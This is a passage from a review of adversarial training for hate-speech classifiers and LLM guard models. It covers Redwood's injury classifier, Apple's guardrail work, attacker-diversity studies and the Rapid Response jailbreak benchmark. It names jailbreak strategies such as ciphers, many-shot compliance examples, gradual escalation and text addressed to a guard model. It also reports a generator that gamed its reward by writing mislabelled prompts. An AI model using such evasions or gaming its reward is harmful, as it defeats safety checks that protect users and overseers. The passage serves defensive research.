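In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) ran the cycle on a larger scale. Twenty trained annotators tried to cause both kinds of mistake, writing hateful texts for the classifier to miss and acceptable texts for it to flag. They produced about 10,000 texts a round, including edited copies. The first classifier was trained on 468,928 texts from 11 existing datasets.

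| Round | All errors | Misses on hateful texts | False alarms on other texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.7% | 49.2% | 64.6% |
| 2 | 34.3% | 29.7% | 38.9% |
| 3 | 27.8% | 35.1% | 20.5% |
| 4 | 27.7% | 31.7% | 23.7% |

The overall error rate halved, but after the second round only false alarms fell further. Misses rose and then settled slightly above their second-round level. The attacks also became harder from the third round, when annotators began taking inspiration from real hateful websites and more of their texts expressed hostility indirectly. Across the rounds with labels for the type of hate, the classifiers missed 46.4% of indirectly hostile texts, compared with 18.2% of threats. They may therefore have improved somewhat even though their miss rate did not fall.

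Fixed test sets separate the two effects because every classifier labels the same texts. Each score below is the average of F1 on hateful texts and F1 on non-hateful texts, out of 100.

| Training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | Round 4 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing datasets | 44.8 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
| With round 1 added | 90.2 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
| With rounds 1 and 2 added | 91.4 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
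| With rounds 1 to 3 added | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

After retraining on first-round attacks, the classifier did twice as well on other attacks from that round but no better on attacks from rounds 3 and 4. A team that tested it only on first-round attacks would have thought the problem nearly solved. Adding second-round attacks to the training data then raised its scores on rounds 3 and 4 by 14 points each, although the data included no attacks from either round.

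Two changes might explain the second round's value. The annotators worked through a list of weaknesses known from earlier research instead of relying on their own ideas, as they had in the first round. They also wrote a contrasting version of each text, with the smallest change that would reverse the correct label, such as replacing an ethnic group with "the local council". A classifier that relies on single words will get one text in such a pair wrong. The published results do not separate the effects of the two changes. The later test sets also contain contrasting versions, so some of the gain may come from the classifier having trained on that format.

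A separate test, HateCheck, supports the result. It consists of 3,728 short texts, each aimed at a specific weakness of hate-speech classifiers. Accuracy on it rose from 60% for the first classifier to 95% for the last. After one round of retraining, the classifier was right on 91% of the hateful texts but only 67% of the non-hateful texts, a lower share than before retraining. The final classifier was right on 95% of the hateful texts and 93% of the non-hateful texts. Vidgen and colleagues caution that their own list of weaknesses resembled the one HateCheck tests, which makes the test less independent.

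Labelling also became harder. Agreement among the people checking the original texts fell from 0.815 in the second round to 0.55 in the third and 0.52 in the fourth, on a scale where 1 means complete agreement. Once the obvious failures are gone, more of the remaining ones are texts whose correct label is disputed.

### Three more rounds, with emoji

Researchers later trained a newer model on the data from these four rounds. It did well on written hate, but its training data contained few emoji. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Hatemoji*, started from that model and continued the rounds with ten annotators, who had to include at least one emoji in every text. The share of texts that fooled the current classifier rose from about 28% in the last text-only round to over 60%, more than in the first round. That share fell by 24 percentage points after one retraining and by only 1 more point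 after the next.

| Classifier | F1 on emoji texts | F1 on text-only test |
|---|---|---|
| Before the emoji rounds | 0.490 | 0.847 |
| After one emoji round | 0.769 | 0.837 |
| After two | 0.762 | 0.842 |
| After three | 0.755 | 0.844 |

Four rounds of training against attackers had given little protection against a kind of text the attackers had not tried. Adding about 2,000 examples of such text to the training data produced nearly all the improvement and barely reduced performance on ordinary text. Accuracy rose from 33% to 83% on a separate set of test sentences in which an emoji replaced the name of the targeted group.

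The second and third emoji rounds brought no further gain. After both the first and second emoji rounds, the classifier wrongly flagged more than half of a set of neutral sentences that only said which group a new manager belonged to. Kirk and colleagues warn that annotators can run out of ideas and start writing simple or unrealistic examples. If that happens, more rounds with the same people and instructions may add little.

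### Redwood's injury classifier

Redwood Research, an AI alignment organisation, wanted a classifier that would almost never miss a harmful result. Its post *Redwood Research’s current project* gives the first goal as a system for which nobody could find a prompt with a noticeable chance of producing one. The team chose a simple task so that people without special training could recognise failures. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth, and a classifier judged whether the new sentence introduced a physical injury. In AXRP's podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), the lead researcher explains that the team left the story model unchanged. Instead, the system drew new sentences until the classifier accepted one.

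Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, attacked the classifier in three ways:

- Contractors wrote passages unaided on a web page that displayed the classifier's score. They could submit a passage if they thought it described an injury and the score was below 0.05. This added 1,492 training examples.
- GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, paraphrased the contractors' passages, and the team kept paraphrases that the classifier passed. This added 12,514.
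- Contractors rewrote existing passages with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and ranked possible replacements by how far they lowered the score. This added 4,904.

Other contractors then labelled all of the nearly 19,000 examples and found that only about 6,400 were real misses. They judged 46% of the unaided passages injurious, 62% of the tool-assisted ones and 21% of the paraphrases. As with the raw texts behind TaeBench, some of the machine-made texts that passed the classifier were harmless. Here the human labels allowed the team to use the failed attacks as harmless training examples.

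The team set the threshold by testing how strict the filter could be before the stories became worse. Human raters compared filtered sentences with unfiltered ones. A 50% preference for the filtered sentences would mean that the filter did no damage, and the team chose the lowest threshold at which the 95% confidence interval for this preference stayed above 48%. The resulting thresholds were between 0.0017 and 0.0021, so the classifier rejected anything it scored above about 0.2% for injury. It rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences.

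A story generator can tolerate that rate of false alarms because it can generate another sentence, but a platform can't ask its users for a different post. In the hypothetical service with 10 million messages a day, the same setting would cause about 2.5 million false alarms a day.

At this threshold, even the classifier with no adversarial training cut the rate of injurious sentences from about 2.4% to 0.003%. Adversarial training made no further measurable difference on ordinary stories. In a test with 2,447 injurious passages, the classifier missed two both before adversarial training and after training on all three kinds of attack, while its false alarm rate fell from 25.5% to 24.5%.

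Adversarial training slowed the attackers down. In the final version of the paper, Ziegler and colleagues report that contractors with the tool took 13 minutes on average to find a failure in the original classifier and 26 minutes in the fully retrained one. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44.

### Attackers' time as a measure

A classifier's accuracy on a set of attacks depends on which classifier the attackers were targeting, so accuracy on old attacks is a poor guide to accuracy on new ones. Redwood's final classifier resisted attacks written against its predecessors, but its accuracy on successful attacks against itself was zero by definition, because an attack succeeded only if the classifier missed it.

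Ordinary test data also has a problem, because a good classifier makes too few mistakes on it to give a precise miss rate. Two misses in 2,447 are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 340, so adversarial training could have halved or doubled the rate without anyone noticing.

Measuring how long attackers take to find a failure avoids both problems. The attackers respond to the current classifier, and each success gives a measurement even when failures are extremely rare in ordinary use. The time per failure also determines the labor cost. A contractor working 40 hours would find about 185 failures at 13 minutes each, or about 92 at 26 minutes each. That difference matters to someone who needs a steady supply of new evasions, but hardly at all to someone who needs only one, particularly if many people can use it.

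The measure depends on who is attacking and what tools they have. Vidgen and colleagues note that their annotators became more skilled during the project, which hides some of the classifier's progress. Redwood dealt with this by assigning contractors at random to a different classifier each day without telling them which one. Small tests are also unreliable. In an informal trial with one contractor, the rewriting tool appeared to speed up attacks tenfold, but in the later comparison it cut attack time by only about 35% to 40%.

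Attack times for different classifiers are also comparable only if the failures are similarly severe. Contractors attacking the more heavily trained classifiers tended to submit borderline cases, such as a remark implying that a character's father had already died. A researcher rated the severity of ten examples per classifier, without knowing which classifier each had fooled, and the examples that fooled later classifiers were milder on average. This suggests that the doubling of attack time understates the improvement if only clear injuries count. But members of Redwood's own team, using the same tool, found examples of direct injury that the contractors had not.

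### Redwood's reassessment

Daniel Ziegler, posting as dmz (2022), soon wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the team had fallen well short of its target and that its first announcement had been too positive. Adversarial training had neither reduced failures on randomly drawn stories nor eliminated severe failures. After publication, a colleague took about 40 minutes to construct a passage with an unmistakable, fatal injury. The classifier scored it at 0.10%, low enough to pass even the strict threshold.

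A follow-up check showed that the classifier had learned little from the attacks. At an ordinary cut-off of 50%, it would have passed more than 99% of the tool-assisted passages held back from training. It had caught attacks mostly because its threshold was a strict 0.2%. Retraining had raised the scores of many attacks from just below that threshold to above it, but the classifier still rated them as unlikely to describe injuries.

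dmz also suspected that the classifier had learned the telltale signs of the contractors' writing and become wary of that style, with no real gain elsewhere. The altered harmless texts that TaeBench-trained detectors wrongly flagged point to the same kind of shortcut. If he is right, the doubled attack time overstates robustness, because contractors slowed down when their usual tricks stopped working, while someone with other habits might get through as fast as before. The slower unaided attacks show only that the effect was not confined to passages written with the tool, since unaided passages from contractors were in the training data too.

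He did not conclude that adversarial training cannot work. The classifier was small, and the team had retrained it only once while the tool was in use, so contractors could repeat a successful trick many times. He recommended retraining much more often and paying contractors for severe failures instead of low scores. The instructions had rewarded the lowest possible score on anything that still counted as an injury, which steered contractors towards borderline cases.

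### Whether hired attackers find only their own kinds of failure

A small group of attackers may teach a classifier about that group and little else. Redwood's hiring gives this concern some support. Surge AI, which supplied many of the contractors, selected people with a background in creative writing, some understanding of AI and a lot of patience. Surge AI said that once the contractors found an attack that worked, they explored variations on it. This produces many examples quickly, but they resemble one another.

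The hate-speech project measured the effect more directly. In the second round, the classifier did well on texts by annotators whose work was also in the training data, but its performance dropped substantially on texts by annotators held out for testing. Some annotators had been using sentence templates in which only the targeted group changed. The team banned these templates and took about half of every test set from annotators who were absent from the training data. Because the scores in the table above include texts by these unfamiliar writers, recognising personal habits cannot fully explain the improvement on rounds 3 and 4.

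The best evidence against the objection comes from a larger experiment on a different task. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021), people wrote sentences for a model to classify as following or not following from a given paragraph. One group faced a model that the team retrained after every round, another faced a model that never changed, and a third wrote without a model. Each group had more than 100 workers and completed 20 rounds. The share of sentences that fooled the retrained model fell, while the share that fooled the unchanging model stayed roughly level. The retrained model had therefore improved, and the workers had not simply got worse.

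The researchers then tested models trained on each of the three datasets on about 1,000 new examples by experts who were not trying to fool any model. For the first four rounds, the data written without a model gave the best results. After 20 rounds, training on attacks against the retrained model led to 26% fewer errors than training on that data. The attacks were also more varied in vocabulary and sentence structure. Wallace and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single round improved accuracy only on other attacks. Their own result suggests that many rounds can also improve accuracy on examples that are not attacks. However, the training and test examples were all about the same ten paragraphs, so the experiment does not test whether the benefit extends to new subjects.

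The objection is most convincing for kinds of attack that nobody in the group attempts, as the jump in errors on emoji shows. The protection partly extends to similar attacks by different people. Teams can act on both findings by keeping a separate group of attackers for testing and by changing the instructions between rounds, as in the second hate-speech round, where the instructions included a list of known weaknesses.

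Kirk and colleagues say that only a small group of annotators is feasible, because people who write hateful text need training and support. Ziegler and colleagues tried to train a language model to write the attacks instead, but did not succeed. Later teams had more capable models for this.

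## Guard models trained against machine-generated attacks

Redwood's contractors took an average of 26 minutes to find one failure in the final injury classifier, even with a rewriting tool. Later teams automated this search with a generator, a language model that writes texts intended to make the guard model misclassify them. They retrain the guard on those texts and, in many designs, update the generator to attack the retrained guard.

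Training a guard model against an attack generator is closer to the min–max formula of Mądry and colleagues than training it on a list of known attacks, because the generator searches for inputs that the model gets wrong. But the formula assumes that permitted changes never alter the correct label. A language model that rewrites text freely can alter it, and may search only a small part of the possible attacks.

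### A small guard at Apple

A team can give a generator one attack seen in use and ask for variants. Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues at Apple started with something broader than a single attack. Their 2025 paper, *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, describes a guard that checks prompts and has 300 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They also tried a guard with 7 billion parameters, but it scored lower on both test sets used for the comparison.

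Experts first listed the kinds of risk, and human red-teamers wrote examples of each, especially borderline cases. Language models then suggested related concepts, put them into sentences that users might type, and varied the style and tone. With paraphrases of existing queries added, the set came to a million texts, half meant to be safe and half meant to be unsafe.

Adding more synthetic text did not reliably improve the guard. On ToxicChat, a test set of real users' prompts to a chatbot, F1 was 0.49 with the original training data, 0.59 with 100,000 synthetic texts added and 0.55 with the full million. F1 rose to 0.77 when the team kept only synthetic texts that closely resembled real examples from ToxicChat. Because this filter matched the training data to the source of the test, the gain could be smaller on other traffic.

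The researchers also looked for wrong labels. They removed examples whose loss stayed unusually high after repeated training, since this can mean that the label is wrong. As a further check, they had several language models vote on each label.

### Rewarding the generator for the guard's mistakes

In the next stage, the team trained the generator, a 7-billion-parameter model, to target the guard's weaknesses. The team calculated the guard's loss on every training example, discarded the 20% with the highest loss as likely errors, and kept the remaining examples with above-average loss. It fine-tuned the generator on these difficult examples, used it to write 10,000 new ones, and trained the guard on those.

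The team then tried reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The reward was the guard's own loss:

$$r = -\log p(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the generated text, $y$ is its intended label, and $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability the guard gives that label. If the generator writes an unsafe text, the reward is 0.11 when the guard puts the probability of "unsafe" at 0.9 and 1.20 when it puts it at 0.3. The training method compares each reward with the average for its batch and penalizes the generator for moving too far from its earlier version.

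The table gives results on ToxicChat. The second score is the all-threshold measure that OpenAI reports for its moderation model.

| Guard | F1 | Score across all thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned public datasets only | 0.686 | 0.737 |
| With texts from the fine-tuned generator | 0.572 | 0.783 |
| With texts after reinforcement learning | 0.566 | 0.776 |
| With texts after a second round | 0.470 | 0.694 |
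| Best previous result, from another team | 0.669 | 0.755 |

Training the guard on texts from the fine-tuned generator lowered its F1 on one test set but raised its overall score across all thresholds. Apparently, the guard ranked prompts better but its threshold no longer suited its new scores, so a different one might have recovered the lost F1. On three other test sets, training on the same texts raised F1 by 0.02 to 0.035.

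Reinforcement learning did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning on both measures, and after a second round the guard did worse than with no generated texts. The experiments support training a guard on difficult synthetic examples, but not the paper's adversarial stage. The paper's best ToxicChat result came from selecting texts that resembled real ones.

Ilin and colleagues say that their methods beat earlier results on three test sets. Their version of one of these, HarmBench, contains only violating prompts, so a guard cannot raise a false alarm and its score across all thresholds is always 1. The previous best guard scored 0.90, so it must have been tested on a different version.

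### When rewriting removes the violation

Ilin and colleagues read the generated texts and found a reason for the disappointing result. The generator had begun to write unsafe prompts when asked for safe ones, and vice versa. A harmless text labelled "unsafe" gets a high reward because the guard correctly classifies it as safe. If the guard gives such a text a 1% probability of being unsafe, the reward is 4.6, nearly four times the reward for the real evasion scored at 30%. The team had treated a very high loss as a sign of a wrong label when cleaning its data, but the generator's reward was highest for texts with such a loss.

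Even without reinforcement learning, a team that collects only the texts a guard passes will concentrate the wrong labels. Suppose a generator rewrites 1,000 violating prompts and 100 of the rewrites are harmless. A guard that catches 95% of violations and falsely flags 1% of harmless texts will pass 45 real violations and 99 harmless rewrites. If the team labels everything that passed as "violating", 69% of those labels are wrong. Unless someone checks the labels, the share of wrong ones grows as the guard catches more violations. A guard that catches 99% of them will pass only 9 real violations along with the same 99 harmless rewrites, so 92% of the labels are wrong.

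In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) count an attack as successful only if the guard lets the rewritten prompt through and a separate test finds that the prompt keeps its original intent. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) trains guards to judge whether an AI agent's actions comply with a policy. It runs each action in an isolated environment and discards cases that its verifier cannot judge. The remaining training cases contain equal numbers of compliant and violating actions.

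Synthetic data needs such checks even when the generator has no reward to exploit. *AprielGuard* (2025), from the software company ServiceNow, describes an 8-billion-parameter guard trained on synthetic data without an adversarial loop. Its developers used keyword searches and a language-model judge to remove texts that were meant to be unsafe but in which the generator had refused or written something safe. Such judges also make mistakes, as the one used for TaeBench did.

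Qi and colleagues also train the guard on correctly labeled, disguised harmless prompts, much as Zhu and colleagues did with altered harmless comments. For each prompt in a training batch, the attack system makes a limited number of attempts against the current guard and stops at the first one the guard misclassifies. The guard then trains on the resulting prompt and the undisguised original, with equal weight, to preserve its performance on ordinary requests. Qi and colleagues report that the trained guard caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe prompts across nine test sets and passed nearly all the harmless prompts in six others.

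### When the generator keeps repeating itself

Apple's generator also failed more obviously when its rewards were too uniform and the training method put fewer limits on it. It soon produced rows of asterisks or repeated the same programming comments.

The usual objective of maximising expected reward can cause a milder form of repetition. As *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) explains, it gives a generator no reason to write anything except the most successful attack. If three attacks have rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the best strategy is to write the first one every time. *Stable-GFlowNet* instead trains the generator to write each attack with a probability proportional to its reward. With only these three attacks, the probabilities would be 37.5%, 33.3% and 29.2%, so the guard would see all of them.

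Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured how far an attacker narrows. A 14-billion-parameter attacker and a smaller chatbot trained against each other for 12 rounds, and the attacker received a reward only for success. At each check, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests. Tava turned the attacks into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and calculated the average distance $d_b$ between attacks on the same request $b$. The share of diversity that remains after $u$ updates is

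$$\frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}$$

After 24 updates, this share was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 in three runs, while the attacker's success rate against the original chatbot rose by 58 to 81 percentage points. A team that tracked only the success rate would have missed that the chatbot was learning from an increasingly narrow set of attacks. Early checks could also mislead, because diversity first rose well above its starting level in two runs. Tava decided when to stop after seeing intermediate results, which makes the error margins less reliable, but the three runs agree closely.

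Once an updated defender blocks an old attack, that attack stops earning a reward, which should help keep attacks varied. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), defender updates delayed the narrowing of attacks, but by the 24th iteration the attacks were similarly narrow with and without updates. *Active Attacks* (2025) reports more success from adapting the environment in which the generator trains. Earlier methods tended to settle on a single category of harm, while the adaptive method found attacks in 6 of 11 categories but none in the other five.

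Removing duplicates takes fewer resources and stops one trick from dominating the training data. AprielGuard's developers discarded new texts whose meaning or wording was too close to one they already had, and *AgentPolicyForge* removes duplicate attack strategies after each round. However, these filters cannot add kinds of attack that the generator never tries.

Older versions of an attacker are also worth keeping. In *FORK* (2026), researchers alternated four updates of an attacker with four of a guardrail, then tested every attacker against every guardrail. The newest attacker was not always the strongest, and the third guardrail update was most vulnerable to an attacker from two updates earlier. Most of the guardrail's improvement came in the early rounds. All these tests used the 65 pairs of tasks from training, so they don't measure how well the guardrail would handle new tasks. Still,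 the early gains fit Apple's experience, where the benefit of a fine-tuned generator levelled off after one iteration.

### Deciding whether to release a retrained guard

If another round of retraining can make a guard worse, a team needs a rule for when to keep the old one. Rajesh Khanna Bolloju proposes one in a 2026 SecWest conference talk, *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*. His team runs automated attackers against the deployed guard, then retrains it on confirmed misses and on legitimate prompts it wrongly blocked. The new model replaces the old one only if recall, the share of violations it catches, holds up and false alarms stay within a set limit.

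The talk is a practitioner's account, and its published summary gives no figures for the size of the budget or how often a model fails the test. The summary mentions that automated attackers find misses in which the guard was confident, which the team's offline tests had not shown. The attackers also report so many supposed false alarms that sorting through them becomes a separate problem.

The two conditions work only together, because a guard can get perfect recall by flagging everything or avoid all false alarms by flagging nothing. To compare two models fairly, a team can set each one's threshold to reach the same allowed false-alarm rate, then compare their recall. This would distinguish a guard that has become worse from one that only needs a new threshold, which Apple's F1 scores don't do clearly.

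The tests also have to be large enough to detect small changes. If a guard catches 95% of 1,000 violating test prompts, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points either way, so a team cannot tell a small decline from noise. If false alarms rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, a test set of 1,000 harmless messages would show only one more, while a large service would produce thousands more a day.

### A small guard that learns from a larger one

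A guard that reads every request also has to be fast. *Adversarial Distilled Retrieval-Augmented Guarding Model for Online Malicious Intent Detection* (Guo, Bian and colleagues, 2025), another paper from Apple, describes a system called ADRAG. The team first trained a teacher model with 395 million parameters. They then used distillation, training a smaller student model with 149 million parameters to reproduce the teacher's output probabilities.

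Before either model classifies a query, a search of a knowledge base retrieves similar past queries and their labels. Without information about the song, a guard model may mistake a request for songs like "I Deserve to Bleed" for a sign of self-harm. User reports and staff decisions add new cases to the knowledge base if enough labels for a case agree. A confirmed mistake can therefore change later verdicts before anyone retrains the model.

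Retrieval also creates a weakness, because a query may resemble an old one in wording but not in meaning. ADRAG's adversarial training mostly alters the retrieved examples. An attack model rewrites them, different search methods select other examples, and a looser limit lets in less relevant ones. The query receives only small changes, such as typing errors. This avoids much of the labelling problem in the other Apple project. A rewritten example may mislead the teacher, but the query keeps its meaning, so the label the teacher has to predict is still correct.

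Guo and colleagues tested ADRAG on eight datasets that they describe as outside its training data. The table shows each guard's F1 score, as a simple average across the eight datasets, and the time within which it handled 99% of queries at 300 queries a second.

| Guard | Parameters | Average F1 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's base model, ordinary fine-tuning | 395 million | 0.842 | 4.4 ms |
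| ADRAG teacher | 395 million | 0.861 | 4.4 ms |
| ADRAG student | 149 million | 0.849 | 3.1 ms |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 0.862 | 50.6 ms |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 0.775 | 50.7 ms |

Retrieval adds about 2 milliseconds, keeping ADRAG's total below 6 milliseconds. The student and the ordinary fine-tuned model both perform nearly as well as WildGuard at a fraction of its size, and the fine-tuned model scores only 0.007 lower than the student. Most of the speed and accuracy therefore came from choosing a good small model and tuning it thoroughly.

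It is also unclear whether ADRAG was trained on data from the eight datasets. The main text names two other datasets as its training data, but an appendix states that the team used each dataset's training portion for both the guard and the knowledge base. If that includes all ten datasets, ADRAG was tested on new texts from datasets already used to train it.

A smaller experiment better isolates the effect of adversarial training. The researchers trained several versions of a guard on one dataset of jailbreaks and tested them on that dataset and five others. Average F1 was 0.557 with ordinary fine-tuning, 0.563 with retrieval, and 0.600 with retrieval and adversarial training. The distilled student scored 0.592. However, retrieval in the adversarially trained version also allowed less similar examples, so it provided context for at least 79% of the queries in every dataset. In the version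 with retrieval alone, it provided context for at most 59% of the queries in any dataset, and for less than 1% in one. Some of the gain may therefore come from the additional examples, although a guard may need adversarial training to use loosely related ones.

### Larger guards and more computing power

In the two-player scheme of *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (2025), increasing a guard model's size from 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters raised its average F1 score across English and three other languages only from 73.4 to 74.7 out of 100. Such scores do not show whether a larger guard is harder to attack.

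Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, studied that question with classifiers from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. The tasks included recognising spam and judging whether a chatbot's answer was harmful. The main attack program added a short string to a text and kept improving the string until the classifier changed its correct verdict.

Without adversarial training, larger models were not always more resistant. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model but less than 20% of the time against one with about 12 billion parameters. On spam, one model was easier to fool than another that was less than a fiftieth of its size.

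Adversarial training worked quickly at every model size. In each round, the team attacked the current classifier, added 200 of the altered texts to a growing pool, and trained on a mix of ordinary texts and texts from the pool. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on unaltered text usually stayed the same or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach the same resistance, but each round took more computation, so they used more overall.

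More computing power helps attackers as well. For a fixed model size, Howe and colleagues plotted the computation an attacker needed to keep a 2% success rate against the computation the defender had spent on adversarial training. The relationship was roughly

$$A \propto D^{s}, \quad s < 1$$

where $A$ is the attacker's computation and $D$ the defender's. If $s$ were 0.5, for example, a defender who spent four times as much would force the attacker to spend only twice as much. So when both sides double their computation, the attacker gains. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually come out ahead if that trend continues.

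These curves do not directly show the cost of defending a real service. The strongest attack used the classifier's internal calculations, which an operator can keep secret. A defender also runs each round of training only once, while this attacker had to optimise a new string for every text. But a larger guard costs more to run on every message, including harmless ones.

Training protected classifiers against some unfamiliar attacks. Classifiers trained against the strongest attack program also resisted a weaker one. Larger models trained on attack strings at the end of a text kept most of their resistance when the string appeared slightly earlier, while smaller models kept less. Training did not reliably protect models of any size when the attacker put the string at the beginning.

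## Retraining a guard model from a single observed attack

A team can use the attack generators described above to look for a guard's weaknesses before anyone exploits them. It can also wait until somebody gets past the guard and then repair it as fast as possible. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) developed this approach for jailbreaks in *Rapid Response*, because defences meant to withstand every attack had a poor record. Outsiders had broken some of these defences within hours of release. The paper's experiments measure how much protection a team can get from one example of an attack, which may be all a log contains when a new evasion first appears.

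### From one attack to a retrained guard

Before retraining, someone has to discover that an attack succeeded. Peng and colleagues assume that the provider cannot recognise a harmful answer while the chatbot is writing it, but can afterwards, when a person or a slower, more expensive model reads the exchange. In the experiments, a large language model reviewed the exchanges.

Another language model then writes variants of the attack, a step the paper calls proliferation. The model reads the observed attack, summarises how it works, and writes a new prompt that uses the same approach to ask for something else harmful. The team made 1,000 attempts for each attack strategy, spread evenly across different harmful requests.

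Next, the team fine-tunes the guard on 5,000 to 6,000 observed attacks and variants, plus an equal number of harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real users' messages to ChatGPT. Training goes through the data once and adjusts a small set of added parameters instead of the whole guard, so each repair takes little compute.

The last step is to reset the threshold. Peng and colleagues chose one that kept the system's refusal rate unchanged, so that attack success would not fall simply because the guard flagged more content overall.

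### Six strategies and their altered versions

The benchmark uses six published jailbreak strategies and an altered version of each. The altered versions imitate attackers who adjust a known method after a fix.

| Strategy | Altered version |
|---|---|
| A language model rewrites a request until it succeeds | Adds translated words, misspellings and random characters |
| The request is hidden inside another task, such as completing a table | Uses a different task |
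| The prompt asks for a warning label in place of a refusal | Adds a further instruction that conflicts with refusing |
| The prompt contains many examples of a chatbot complying | Contains more examples |
| The conversation moves gradually towards a forbidden subject | Encodes the user's messages |
| The request is written in a cipher | Uses a different code |

The guard was Llama Guard 2, an 8-billion-parameter model, and it read only the prompts. It protected three chatbots in turn: GPT-4o, a small Llama 3 model and a small Mistral model. The training attacks, the test attacks and the altered attacks each used a separate set of 100 harmful requests, so the guard could not do well by memorising the requests.

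At first, the guard caught the strategy with many examples every time. The researchers got it past the guard by adding text addressed to the guard, which is a language model and tends to follow instructions. The strategy still failed against GPT-4o, so the tests on that model covered only the other five strategies.

### Five defences built from the same examples

Peng and colleagues compared five ways of using the observed attacks and their variants:

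- The team fine-tunes the guard, as described above.
- A language model writes regular expressions, which are patterns that match particular strings of characters. It tries up to five times per attack to find a pattern that matches the attack and none of a fixed set of harmless prompts. The system blocks any prompt that matches any pattern.
- A simple classifier separates attacks from harmless prompts by their embeddings.
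- The guard keeps its old parameters but receives the five most similar known attacks along with each new prompt.
- A language model writes a short reminder of the chatbot's principles, and the system adds it to the user's prompt.

Fine-tuning gave the best results. With one observed example per strategy, it cut the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% on those strategies and 93.6% on the altered versions. These reductions are relative to the starting rate, so if half of all attempts had succeeded before the repair, 0.2% would succeed afterwards with an observed strategy and 3.2% with an altered one. An attacker whose attempts succeeded independently at those rates would need about 500 tries on average with an observed strategy and 31 with an altered one, and someone with a program that writes prompts could easily make 31.

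The averages can also hide a strategy that still works. If a guard blocks every attempt with five strategies but lets through 10% of attempts with a sixth, the average success rate across the six is only 1.7%, but attackers will use the sixth.

Regular expressions were the only other defence that cut the success rate of seen strategies by more than a factor of 15 after one example. They lost much more of their effect than fine-tuning did when the attacks were altered. A regular expression matches characters, and a different cipher changes nearly all of them without changing the idea of the attack. However, a moderator can read a regular expression, install it at once and delete it if it causes trouble, so a provider could reasonably use regular expressions as a stopgap until the retrained guard is ready.

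### Why more variants helped more than a better writer

The researchers also trained the guard without variants, repeating the one observed attack per strategy until the dataset was the usual size. The attack success rate, averaged over seen and altered attacks, was then 12%, compared with about 1.3% with 1,000 variant attempts per strategy.

This is probably because a single example doesn't show the guard which feature to flag. An attack that asks about identity theft in a prompt written as a film script could teach it to flag film scripts, identity theft, or prompts of that length. The variants keep the method and change the subject, so the method becomes the most reliable sign of an attack.

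Using a better model to write the variants had a smaller effect. Peng and colleagues tried models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, ranked by a test of general knowledge. Going from the weakest to the strongest lowered the attack success rate of the fine-tuned guard by about 40%, but some steps up raised it. Imitating an existing attack may not require much general knowledge. The researchers suggest that other qualities matter more, such as how varied the model's output is, how closely the model resembles the one that wrote the original attacks, and how often it complies with requests to write harmful prompts.

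Some variants also changed the meaning of the original request. In one published example, a request for a weapon became a request for a device to warn neighbours of an emergency, although the surrounding text still imitated the original jailbreak. The paper says there were many unfaithful variants and describes no step for removing them. Apple's researchers had the same problem when their generator wrote harmless prompts under the label "unsafe". The harm is harder to judge here, because a provider might be content to block any prompt that uses a known jailbreak, but the guard may also learn to block harmless prompts that share only the jailbreak's form.

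### What the refusal test can show

Peng and colleagues checked for false alarms by measuring how often each system refused harmless WildChat prompts. All five defences raised the refusal rate somewhat, and fine-tuning raised it least. This is good evidence that the fine-tuned guard had not simply become stricter on all prompts.

The test is weaker evidence about prompts that resemble attacks. Few people ask a chatbot to solve a cipher or complete a half-written program with odd comments in it, so a guard could refuse all such requests and barely change the overall rate. Two moderation tools had also removed inappropriate messages from the WildChat data used in the test. Those tools make false alarms too, so they probably removed some of the harmless prompts that a guard is most likely to flag by mistake.

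Fine-tuning had a further advantage because its harmless training examples came from WildChat as well. As Peng and colleagues point out, Llama Guard 2 had probably never seen that dataset, so part of the good result may come from the guard adapting to WildChat in particular, where people write differently from the customers of a bank or a toll-road company. The threshold was also set on the training data. A model usually scores prompts it has trained on more accurately than new ones, so a threshold that gives 2% false alarms on the training prompts can give more on live traffic. A provider can avoid this by setting the threshold on recent harmless messages kept out of training.

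### Attackers who respond to the repair

The altered attacks in the benchmark imitate an attacker's next move, but the researchers chose them in advance, and nobody searched for attacks that the retrained guard still missed. Redwood's contractors did this with the injury classifier and kept finding failures after every retraining, though more slowly. The 93.6% reduction therefore measures how far a repair extends to nearby variations, and a persistent attacker could find attacks that work better than those.

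Every altered attack also belonged to a strategy already represented in the training data, so the benchmark does not test the guard on new strategies. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know about rapid response may design attacks around its weaknesses, and they leave that possibility to later research.

Variant generation stays close to one attack that somebody has already used. The automated red-teaming system from Qi and colleagues, described in the previous section, instead searches for new methods and may find some that no user has tried. A team could use both, as Peng and colleagues suggest.

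### How quickly somebody notices

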